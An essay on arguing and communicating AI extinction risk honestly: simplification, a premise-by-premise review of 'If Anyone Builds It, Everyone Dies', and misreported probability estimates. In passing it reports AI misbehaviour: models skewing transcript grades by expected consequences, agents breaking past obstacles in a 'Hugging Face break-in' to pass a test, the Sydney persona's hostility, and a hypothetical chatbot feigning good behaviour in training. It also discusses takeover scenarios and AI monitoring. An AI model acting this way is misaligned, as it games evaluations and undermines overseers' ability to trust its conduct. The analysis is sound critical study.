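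That may describe campaigns accurately, but it doesn't show that bad reasoning helps them win, since failed campaigns may reason just as badly. To find out, someone would have to compare careful campaigns with careless ones that had similar money and support. The experiments by Kerr and colleagues come closest, and their results were mixed. The balanced text on nuclear power earned more trust, while the persuasive text earned more support. In a debate under *A Dissent on Honesty*, one participant argues that AI campaigners in particular should be careful because they are trying to spread a truth about AI risk, and lying makes that harder.

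### Simpler words and simpler arguments

A writer can make a text easier to read without making it less honest by replacing technical terms with familiar ones and keeping every step of the reasoning. Cutting steps or qualifications is riskier, because the remaining argument may no longer support the conclusion.

Changing only the words often isn't enough, though. *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky) criticises attempts to explain AI risk by shortening an expert's argument sentence by sentence. The post describes a poster made for the campaign group Pause AI, which contrasted a narrow AI that learns chess by playing it with an AGI that invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. The writer's partner took this to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The poster had kept an incidental detail and lost the main point, that an AGI can do many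 different tasks.

Another example compares humans with orangutans. The original said that an orangutan uses a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan, and asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The rewrite uses chimpanzees. They are stronger than people, but people are more intelligent and can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos, so are chimps better off because humans exist? The reasoning is the same and a child could follow it. (The writer hadn't tested the rewrites on audiences, and says so.)

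The post also suggests that writers imagine a listener summarising the argument back to them. If the summary contains a mistake that the text makes likely, the writer has simplified the wrong thing.

### Which omissions are fair

Every short text leaves things out. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* observes that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. A writer can reasonably treat an omission as fair if learning the omitted fact would not change the reader's conclusion.

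The AI model Claude wrote a sentence for *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* saying that developers make AI systems by "repeatedly tweaking random systems until they do what we want". The next sentence concludes that the developers don't fully understand how the systems work inside. This description leaves out the mathematics that determines how to adjust each number in the system. The omission is acceptable because a reader who learned about the mathematics would still accept the conclusion, since knowing how to adjust the numbers doesn't tell anyone what the finished system has learned.

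If a video announced the support of "112 lawmakers" over a shot of the House of Commons, many viewers would conclude that about a sixth of MPs had signed. By the commenter's count, the share was about one in twenty, and viewers who learned this would change their minds about how much backing the campaign had in the Commons. The omission is therefore misleading, and adding "including about 35 MPs" would fix it. ControlAI's statement that it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" is similarly ambiguous about how many were members, a number lgonza put at 18.

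Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on what the reader is supposed to conclude from it. Alfour used the figure of 112 to show that lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction, and the breakdown by chamber does less damage to that claim. OliviaJ could leave extinction out of a meeting about bioweapons if the bioweapons policy makes sense without it, but not when an official asked what worried her most. Simon's shortened quotation is clearly unacceptable because the missing sentence changes what a reader thinks Schneider was recommending.

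Writers who know their conclusion is right tend to assume that no omitted fact could change it. A safer approach is to give test readers the draft, then tell them what it leaves out and ask whether they have changed their minds. A reader who becomes much less confident, or would no longer do what the writer recommends, should count as having changed their mind. The writer should tell test readers about all the omissions together, because ten small ones may mislead people even if none would alone.

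### Easy texts and confident readers

A simple text can pass this test and still make people too sure of their own judgement. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave 73 German adults real articles about health claims, such as that chillies lower blood pressure. Some articles came from the popular press and others from publications for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, felt surer that they understood the issue and saw less need to consult an expert.

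Animated videos have a similar effect. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students videos about psychology studies, narrated with either a plain-language script or the original scientific abstract. On a seven-point scale, the plain versions averaged 5.16 for trustworthiness and the technical ones 4.56. Viewers of the plain versions were also more confident that they could judge whether the study was right (3.52 against 3.11), though their average was still below the middle of the scale. They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information.

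Warning people about the effect didn't help. Half the students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining it, and their ratings were about the same as the other students'. In earlier experiments that Salzmann and colleagues review, telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the effect without removing it. Some other studies have found the opposite effect, with readers trusting a text more when it has references and details of methods.

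None of these experiments was about AI, and they measured readers' confidence, not whether it was misplaced. But the readers were not experts, and reading an easy article on a hard subject doesn't enable anyone to judge the research behind it. Easy writing also lends credibility to false claims as readily as to true ones.

Prior beliefs also seem to matter. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) studied 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy texts influenced their judgement only when the claim fitted that belief. The sample is small, but if the result holds for AI, a simple video about extinction will inflate confidence most among viewers who were already worried, and a simple rebuttal will inflate it most among those who weren't. Both should explain in the main text, in equally simple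 words, what experts disagree about.

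## Making an argument that readers can check

Most readers can't check the research behind a warning about AI, but they can check the argument if its author lays out each step and what supports it. A book has room to do this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a good test case because reviewers have critiqued its argument in detail, including some who share the authors' worry.

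### The argument in seven premises

*Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, summarises the book chapter by chapter. Kraus (2025) covers much of the same material in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for Lawfare, a site about law and security. Together, the two summaries give an argument with seven premises. The last column lists observations that would weaken each premise.

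| Premise | What Yudkowsky and Soares offer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies can build superintelligence, and will unless somebody stops them | Company plans, the profit motive, and the lack of any physical law against it | AI progress stalls for years despite much more money and computing power |
| 2. Engineers grow these systems instead of designing them, so they can't read or set a system's goals | A description of how training works | Tools that read a system's goals from its internal numbers and correctly predict what it will do |
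| 3. An AI trained to succeed at hard tasks will come to want things | Analogies with a robotaxi and a chess program | Very capable agents that stop when blocked and never protect their goals from change |
| 4. It will want things its makers didn't intend | An analogy with human evolution, parables, and some real incidents | Systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, even when they seem to be unobserved |
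| 5. Pursuing those things will lead it to get rid of humans | Mostly reasoning from general principles, with answers to five objections | Good reasons to think that an AI could achieve most likely goals while leaving people alone |
| 6. Humans would lose the conflict | A parable, a comparison of 1825 cavalry with a modern army, facts about computer speed, and a story | Evidence that slow experiments, good security or rival AI systems would hold it back |
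| 7. Humans get only one try | Comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security | Safety methods that keep working as models become much more capable |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and that governments should therefore stop AI development. The call to stop development depends on premise 1, but the prediction doesn't. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could accept the other six premises and still see no need to act soon.

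Premise 2 has the most direct evidence, and the reviewers largely accept it. The later premises rely much more on analogy and general reasoning, and most of the criticism concerns them.

### The condition missing from the title

The claim in the text is narrower than the one on the cover. The full version, which Kraus quotes, is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The authors evidently think that better methods could change the outcome. According to Scott Alexander's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they want a ban lasting decades rather than forever, and they suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced humans work on AI safety.

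This qualification matters because people who know only the title might reasonably support a permanent ban, and some of them would settle for a temporary one if they knew about the condition. Many more people see a title than read the book. A title can't hold every qualification, but the publisher could have put this one in the subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, which also omits it.

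The condition is also vague. If somebody built a superintelligence and everyone survived, a defender could say that the techniques weren't even remotely like current ones. The authors could prevent this by naming an advance that would make them withdraw the claim, such as a reliable way to read an AI's goals.

The word "superintelligence" causes a similar problem. Kraus quotes two descriptions, one of a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and one of a system smarter than humanity collectively. People working together would have a better chance against an AI that fit only the first description.

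### From capability to wanting

The reviewer at Changing Lanes thinks the argument fails at premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a robotaxi driving from city hall to the airport. Its makers could train it to follow a fixed list of turns, but that would work in only one city. A taxi that works anywhere has to build its own map and plan its own route, and Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a system this adaptable must want to arrive.

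The reviewer replies that the taxi would drive round a closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen. The example doesn't explain why the taxi would mind being switched off or given a new destination. Yet premises 4 to 6 all assume that an AI has goals it will protect, and the chapter that has to establish this is only about 2,500 words long.

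Part of the disagreement is about the word "want". Kraus explains that Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to anything that acts as if it were pursuing a goal, so in their sense the chess program Stockfish wants to win. The reviewer asks for proof of "genuine" preferences, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to prove that much, because an AI that defeated every attempt to stop it would be just as dangerous if it had no inner life.

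A narrower form of the objection still holds, though. Stockfish plays to win within a game but never tries to stop anyone from closing the program. The argument requires an AI that pursues goals across many situations and resists changes to them, and neither the taxi nor the chess program does that.

This premise can be tested experimentally, and the reviewer has since changed position slightly. A note on the reposted review describes a test in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. For the same transcripts, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when a negative grade would supposedly get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would. The reviewer concludes that these models were choosing grades based on the consequences they expected, which is "not yet a goal" but points towards one.

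A reader commented that the Hugging Face break-in was a clearer case, because the AI agents behaved as though they wanted to pass a test. The break-in is better evidence of persistence, since the agents got past real obstacles. But they were still pursuing a task people had given them, and the incident doesn't show an AI protecting its goals from change. The comment is still a good model for other writers, because it identifies the premise, the new evidence and the limits of that evidence.

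### What analogies and parables can show

Premise 4 rests mostly on an analogy with evolution. Evolution favoured humans who had descendants, but people ended up wanting ice cream, status and Buddhist enlightenment, and many use contraception. In the same way, a company might train an AI to be helpful and end up with one that wants something else. A single example can prove that this kind of mismatch is possible, but not that it is almost inevitable, especially if training differs from evolution in ways that matter.

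Kraus points out that no engineer was overseeing evolution, pausing it to inspect the results and correcting mistakes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that training adjusts the numbers inside a model directly, while evolution selects much more crudely among whole genomes. (The three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.)

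One analogy is easy to answer with another, so exchanges of analogies could go on forever. In their online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier, then list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't improve or copy themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from explosives, whereas AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

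An analogy is more useful if the writer says which similarity matters and which difference is most likely to make the analogy fail. For example, evolution and AI training both select for results rather than motives, but AI companies, unlike evolution, can examine what they have made and try again. A reader who knows this can ask whether the corrections change an AI's motives or only its behaviour when someone is checking.

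Parables are weaker evidence than analogies, because the author decides how they end. Alexander quotes one, set two million years ago, in which gods compete through the species they have created. The god of the apes announces that it is about to win. The other gods object that apes have no claws or poison, and the redwood-god says that no animal can think its way into orbit without a metabolism that makes rocket fuel.

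Yudkowsky and Soares's parable is a good explanation of why a list of an AI's present tools may be a poor guide to what it could do later. But they chose the one species that succeeded, and our ancestors had two million years of trial and error, so we can't learn from the parable whether an AI could do something similar in months.

A second parable contains more of an argument. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep people chatting, and it becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, it cages people and forces them to chat. In others, it prefers artificial partners, or meaningless strings of text, or angry people. The same training could have produced any of these preferences, so the company couldn't tell from the training which one Mink had. Researchers could look for this in real models by training several in the same way and comparing what they do in unfamiliar situations.

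### Examples that don't fit

Clara Collier is worried about superintelligence herself, but in *More Was Possible* she calls the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unsound (Collier, 2025). For example, they present Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, as evidence that AI systems develop in alien ways. Collier says that jealousy is a very human motive, and that developers have since made such open hostility extremely rare. She agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that these fixes may fail on more powerful systems, but thinks they should have told readers that the fixes exist.

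She also questions how much the conclusion depends on premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that engineers grow AI systems and can't insert values by hand, so the systems will have strange values. But in 2006, when Yudkowsky expected people to write AI by hand, he also concluded that it would have strange values, because its goals would shift as it rapidly improved itself. Two different arguments can support the same conclusion, so this isn't a contradiction. But readers who find a flaw in premise 2 should know that Yudkowsky and Soares would still believe the conclusion, and why.

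A writer can find premises in a draft that aren't their real reasons by imagining that each one turned out to be false. If their conclusion wouldn't change, readers who check that premise are wasting their time.

### One try

The authors think humanity gets one chance to align a superintelligence (premise 7). Collier's main complaint is that this assumes a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI that is less capable than humans to AI that is far more capable. If progress is gradual, engineers can learn from each generation of models. She found only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

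Each of them seems partly right. However slow progress is, there will be a first AI that could win a conflict with humanity if it tried, and engineers can't safely practise on that one. Yudkowsky can make this point without assuming a fast takeoff, but he needs to assume something like one to show that failure is almost certain, because under gradual progress the first such AI would closely resemble an earlier one that engineers had already tested.

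The supplement compares relying on those tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus answers that the authors never make clear why they expect such a clean break between an AI that is safe to study and one that can kill everyone. The comparison can also support relying on tests, since Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, succeeded in 1976 after testing on Earth.

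Alexander recommends the book to ordinary readers as an introduction but finds the same gap. In the book's story, an AI suddenly becomes dangerous because of a new technique for using more computer chips at once. Alexander calls this an unjustified assumption. He says that if the authors think such a jump is likely, they should spend more time arguing for it, since this belief is what divides them from more moderate colleagues.

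Collier thinks the omission also affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful chips available in 2024. Such monitoring makes sense if one AI could suddenly escape all control, but it makes less sense if many AI systems improve slowly and can monitor each other.

### Three unsettled questions

Kraus thinks the book's confidence is premature because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. He doesn't think anyone has refuted the book.

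He thinks the best hope for alignment is to use AI systems to help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and they add in the supplement that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is both clever enough to be useful and safe enough to use. Neither side can settle this question of degree by reasoning alone. One relevant test would be to give human experts a mix of sound and subtly flawed AI-written proposals and see how often they can tell them apart.

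On whether a misaligned AI would win, Kraus suggests that cheap language models could monitor stronger ones, and that billions of other AI agents might resist any single system that tried to take over. The authors answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents loyal, so the agents might join forces against us. This reply depends on alignment being as hard as premise 4 implies. A reader who doubts premise 4 has no reason to accept it, so the authors can't count it as separate support for premise 6.

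Kraus also thinks that job losses, scams or attacks involving AI could alarm the public into demanding regulation before superintelligence arrives. The authors say in the supplement that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. The alarm of September 2026 supports Kraus's expectation that people would notice, but it doesn't yet refute the authors, because it hasn't shown that people will respond effectively.

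### When a true claim has a bad argument

Even if critics are right about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is safe, since people often give bad reasons for things that are true. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, separates three claims that critics often reject together: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut AI development down. Kendiukhov finds the arguments sound, but thinks the title would be true even if more than 95% of them failed. He adds that a shutdown doesn't require certainty, only a risk too large to neglect.

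The distinction is correct and useful to anyone reviewing a warning. An author still has to argue well, because people who reject the book's reasons need other reasons to believe its title. Kendiukhov's own reason is that humanity would have to solve many different hard problems at once, under time pressure.

The reviewer at Changing Lanes instead sees the argument as a chain that breaks if any link fails. Steven Pinker made this complaint more harshly in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), accusing people who fear AI of adding "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning.

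The way a writer divides up the problem can determine the estimated probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, the probability of survival is about 33% and the probability of catastrophe is about 67%.

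The premises of real arguments aren't independent. For example, an AI that is good at hiding strange goals is probably also good at winning a conflict with humans. A fair author would calculate the result twice, treating the premises first as independent and then as dependent, and explain any difference.

### Whether anyone could prove the warning false

Barnett and colleagues make their main charge in their title, calling the stories unfalsifiable, which means that no observation could show them to be false. Barnett had earlier complained that researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the disaster. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised the same problem in a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026. She said scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature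 of religious arguments".

The claim in the book's title is hard to test, because somebody would have to build a superintelligence, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result. But the claim that a superintelligence would be safe is equally untested. If optimists and pessimists expect to see the same things until somebody builds one, neither side can fairly accuse the other of making an unfalsifiable claim.

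People who disagree about a forecast of future AI systems expect different things to happen, so they can test the forecast through its premises. If models grow much more capable for years and developers' safety methods keep working, premise 7 will look weaker. If models start to resist changes to their goals without any prompting, premise 3 will look stronger. Writers should say in advance which results would change their minds, because it is easy to explain away a result after it arrives.

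Deception makes an argument harder to check. Mink behaves well in training because that keeps its makers happy, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe. But if bad behaviour would make a writer more worried, probability theory requires good behaviour to make them less worried, at least slightly. A writer who treats every bad result as confirmation and every good one as a trick breaks this rule.

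Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. They expect a dangerous model to misbehave in a certain test 40% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the model misbehaves, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 80%. If it behaves well, the chance falls to 40%. The fall would be smaller if dangerous models were better at hiding, but good behaviour would still lower the chance as long as misbehaviour would raise it.

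Khlaaf and other critics in the CNN report also wanted to know how an AI would kill everyone. Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that humans can't imagine. The book begins with the similar idea that anyone who played the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would lose, though nobody could predict the moves. But that prediction is easy because Carlsen has a long record of beating people, which a superintelligence doesn't have.

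Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a PhD in microbiology, calls it "handwaving" to say that AI could cause harm by some unknown method, and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments make policy. If he means proof of each step, that asks too much, since governments prepare for dangers they can't fully describe. But readers can reasonably ask an author to describe one route in enough detail for an expert to criticise. Xing criticised one such route, an engineered virus, by pointing out how many steps have to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. His criticism doesn't rule out other routes, but an author who answers every such objection by appealing to an unknown method gives readers nothing to check.

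Sceptics can make falsifiable claims too. A researcher at the policy institute RAND wrote in Scientific American that their team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widespread. A single good scenario would refute this hypothesis. But "conclusively" is a very high standard, and a team might fail to find a scenario only because it lacked imagination.

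### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), arguing that debates reward "zingers and gotchas" and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. In a public reply, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's sentences aloud and ask "Really? Really?" after each.

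Their most useful disagreement is about whether intelligence is one thing that can keep increasing. Pinker thinks it isn't, and his view has consequences that people can check. In 2022, GPT-3 failed a question about how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and says Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson likewise recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Later models passed the trophy test, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

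Pinker has conceded part of this. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

Alexander's positive evidence includes a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test. This is a good reason to say that one model can be more intelligent than another overall, but it doesn't show that improvement will continue past human level. Alexander argues that nobody has a convincing reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, but that only means we don't know where it is.

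Pinker's other premise, that knowledge of the world requires observation and experiment, has held up better. It matters for premise 6 because slow experiments would give humans time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that a superintelligence could use simulations and extract far more from existing data. It would count against Pinker if AI systems began to design working drugs or materials with only a few experiments, and against Yudkowsky and Soares if the systems kept needing as many as human teams do.

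Elsewhere Pinker is less careful. He calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip machine. But the reviewer at Changing Lanes was surprised to find that Yudkowsky and Soares don't use that scenario in their book, so refuting it doesn't refute their argument.

In November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Its first part, headed "Really? Really?", opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and then kills the survivors with drones. The passage does sound absurd, but sounding absurd isn't a flaw in an argument, whether Pinker or Alexander raises the objection.

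Pinker also discusses the chance of extinction, then says the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". Readers could easily take this as a forecast of extinction in 2027, although the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. The Irish Times column blurred Hubinger's forecast in much the same way.

Other sceptics have made weaker arguments. In his review of the book, Alexander lists replies he keeps hearing, such as that an earlier prediction of disaster failed, or that the real danger is something else. Earlier failures are a reason for caution, but they can't show that this prediction is wrong, and two dangers can both be real. A blogger at The Deep Dish has come to think the fears are silly, but is still embarrassed by fellow sceptics who say only that believers have read too much science fiction or reinvented religion.

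Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* takes a more serious version of this approach. It argues that the real counter-argument is about framing, because the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. That may explain why Coxon's warning spread so easily, but it doesn't help readers judge whether any of the seven premises is false.

Alexander and Pinker may agree about more than their tone suggests. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, but neither wants a ban. If so, they might have told readers more by discussing which regulations would work than by arguing about whose views were ridiculous.

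### Writing a checkable argument

In a small 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine-learning researchers to read and rate several introductions to AI risk. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. The study is now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much, and it measured which pieces the researchers liked, not whether the arguments were sound.

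Whatever the audience, it matters which objections a writer answers. Collier says that all the objections in the book's chapter on why an AI would kill us date from 2008 or earlier. Alexander suspects that many readers object instead that people have predicted many disasters, such as overpopulation, and that reacting drastically to all of them would have done great harm. These readers need to hear why AI deserves more concern than the predicted disasters that didn't happen, which more detail about alignment won't explain.

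A writer on either side can make an argument checkable in five steps:

1. State the conclusion in one sentence, and choose deliberately between "could", "probably will" and "will".
2. Put the condition beside it, in the headline too if it fits, and define any term on which the condition depends.
3. List the premises and say whether each rests on evidence, analogy or judgement. Remove any that the conclusion doesn't need.
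4. Name the weakest premise and say what would make you give it up.
5. Answer the best objection that informed opponents make today, in words they would accept as their own.

For the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the result could be as short as this:

> If a company uses today's training methods to build an AI smarter than all of humanity, we expect it to kill everyone. Engineers can't choose or read such a system's goals, so its goals will probably conflict with our survival, and we don't think people could stop it. Our weakest premise is that safety methods tested on weaker systems will fail on this one. We would give it up if those methods kept working, without nasty surprises, through several large jumps in ability. Critics say that engineers will fix problems gradually, as they do with other technology. We agree they will fix many, but they can't safely test the first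 AI able to defeat us.

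## Stating how likely the danger is

An argument can convince readers that AI could kill everyone without giving them any idea how likely that is, so people who warn the public often give a probability. In the best-known example, Evan Hubinger replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation post on September 8, 2026, and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

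A reader needs every part of that sentence. The estimate is one person's, its lower limit is 10%, the event is the death of all humans, and the period runs to about September 2036.

### One estimate in the press

Some journalists reported all of this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the post almost word for word. Financial Express explained that the figure was Hubinger's own view, not an Anthropic forecast, and that he considered the risk from present models low.

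Others changed the date, the speaker or both. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, got both wrong in the headline but right in the article. The Irish Times column that opened with the 2030 forecast made the same two mistakes. Later that week O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, quoted Coxon on "the end of the decade" and then said Coxon put the probability at about 10 per cent. That is partly right, because Coxon had by then given a conditional figure of 10% in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), but it was for ten years, not for 2030.

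The confusion probably began with the word "decade". Coxon meant the calendar decade, which ends in 2030, and Hubinger meant ten years. Axios merged the two meanings in its opening line, where it reported that three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

Some mistakes also weakened the warnings. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's later date to Coxon. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post did not include. *Shut It Down* (Briefly News, 2026) quoted the estimate correctly but called Hubinger a former employee.

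Critics of the number were no more careful. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the words "within the next decade" and a few lines later describes the estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the same mistake in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted* (2026), in a passage that urges readers to question where predictions come from. The mistake seems careless, since neither critic had any reason to make the forecast scarier, but anyone who calls an estimate meaningless should still describe it accurately.

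### How much the date matters

Suppose Hubinger had said exactly 10%, and suppose the risk is the same every year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, and a chance of 0.9^(t/10) of surviving t years. About 4.3 years separate the post from the end of 2030, so the chance of extinction by then is

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%.

At the same constant rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean a chance of about 22% within ten years, so the misreporting more than doubled the stated danger. Hubinger said "more than 10%", so his real figure might be 22% or higher, but nothing in the post shows that it is.

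Constant risk means that the chance of extinction is the same each year, here about 1%, provided people are still alive when the year begins. That assumption is sensible for asteroids but doesn't fit Hubinger's view of AI. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, so most of the risk depends on when that happens. If there were no danger before 2029 and a constant danger afterwards, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be 2.7%. If all the danger came in the next four years, that chance would be 10%.

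The 4.4% figure illustrates the size of the mistake, and nobody should quote it as Hubinger's estimate for 2030. A journalist who wants that estimate has to ask him for it.

### What kind of number this is

An insurer can estimate that 10% of young drivers will make a claim this year by counting claims from earlier years. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction that way, so Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. He considers the event at least as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

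Degrees of belief can be better or worse. They have to be consistent with each other, so nobody can sensibly give extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and a 5% chance by 2050. They should change in response to new evidence. A person who makes many forecasts can also check whether events they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time.

A single forecast of extinction is almost impossible to check in this way. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the second person by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, because they gave survival a probability of 99.9% and the first person gave it 90%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

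Journalists nevertheless compile these numbers. Shendruk lists Sam Altman of OpenAI at above 0%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the chance of extinction. But Amodei's 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes in which people survive.

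Even one person's numbers can describe different events. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also put the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at up to 50-50. A table that lists one p(doom) per person can include only one of these estimates, and readers can't tell which event it refers to.

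### The case against publishing it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases of AI causing extinction, or events similar enough to substitute for them, from which to estimate a probability as insurers do. Nor is there a theory of AI comparable to the laws of physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and in a passage that Shendruk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. They think governments shouldn't restrict what people do based on such hunches.

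Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's. But epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to draw on during the COVID pandemic. Gold wants AI researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND policy institute calls the predictions "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

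Véliz objects to prediction as a use of power. A tech executive who announces that a product will change the world is selling it, and people who believe the announcement help it come true by buying the product. This is a good reason to distrust sales forecasts, but it applies less well to predictions of extinction, because people who believe they are in danger usually try to prevent it. Véliz answers that frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety. That could happen, although Hubinger made no such promise and said his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

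Véliz also writes, in a passage quoted by The Irish Times, that forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". But just before that, she says the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is probably closer to the truth than the far higher figures other forecasters gave. If we can make that comparison, we aren't completely clueless.

Another worry is that the number distracts people from better questions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) retells a story about a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the company never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes, which it sold, or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a 10% estimate of the chance of disaster doesn't explain how the disaster would happen or what might stop it.

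### The case for publishing it

Gold writes that AI "of course" poses serious risks, and Hubinger would say the same. Without a number, nobody could tell that they disagree.

The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered in 1951 that people can agree on a phrase but mean different odds by it. A report had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

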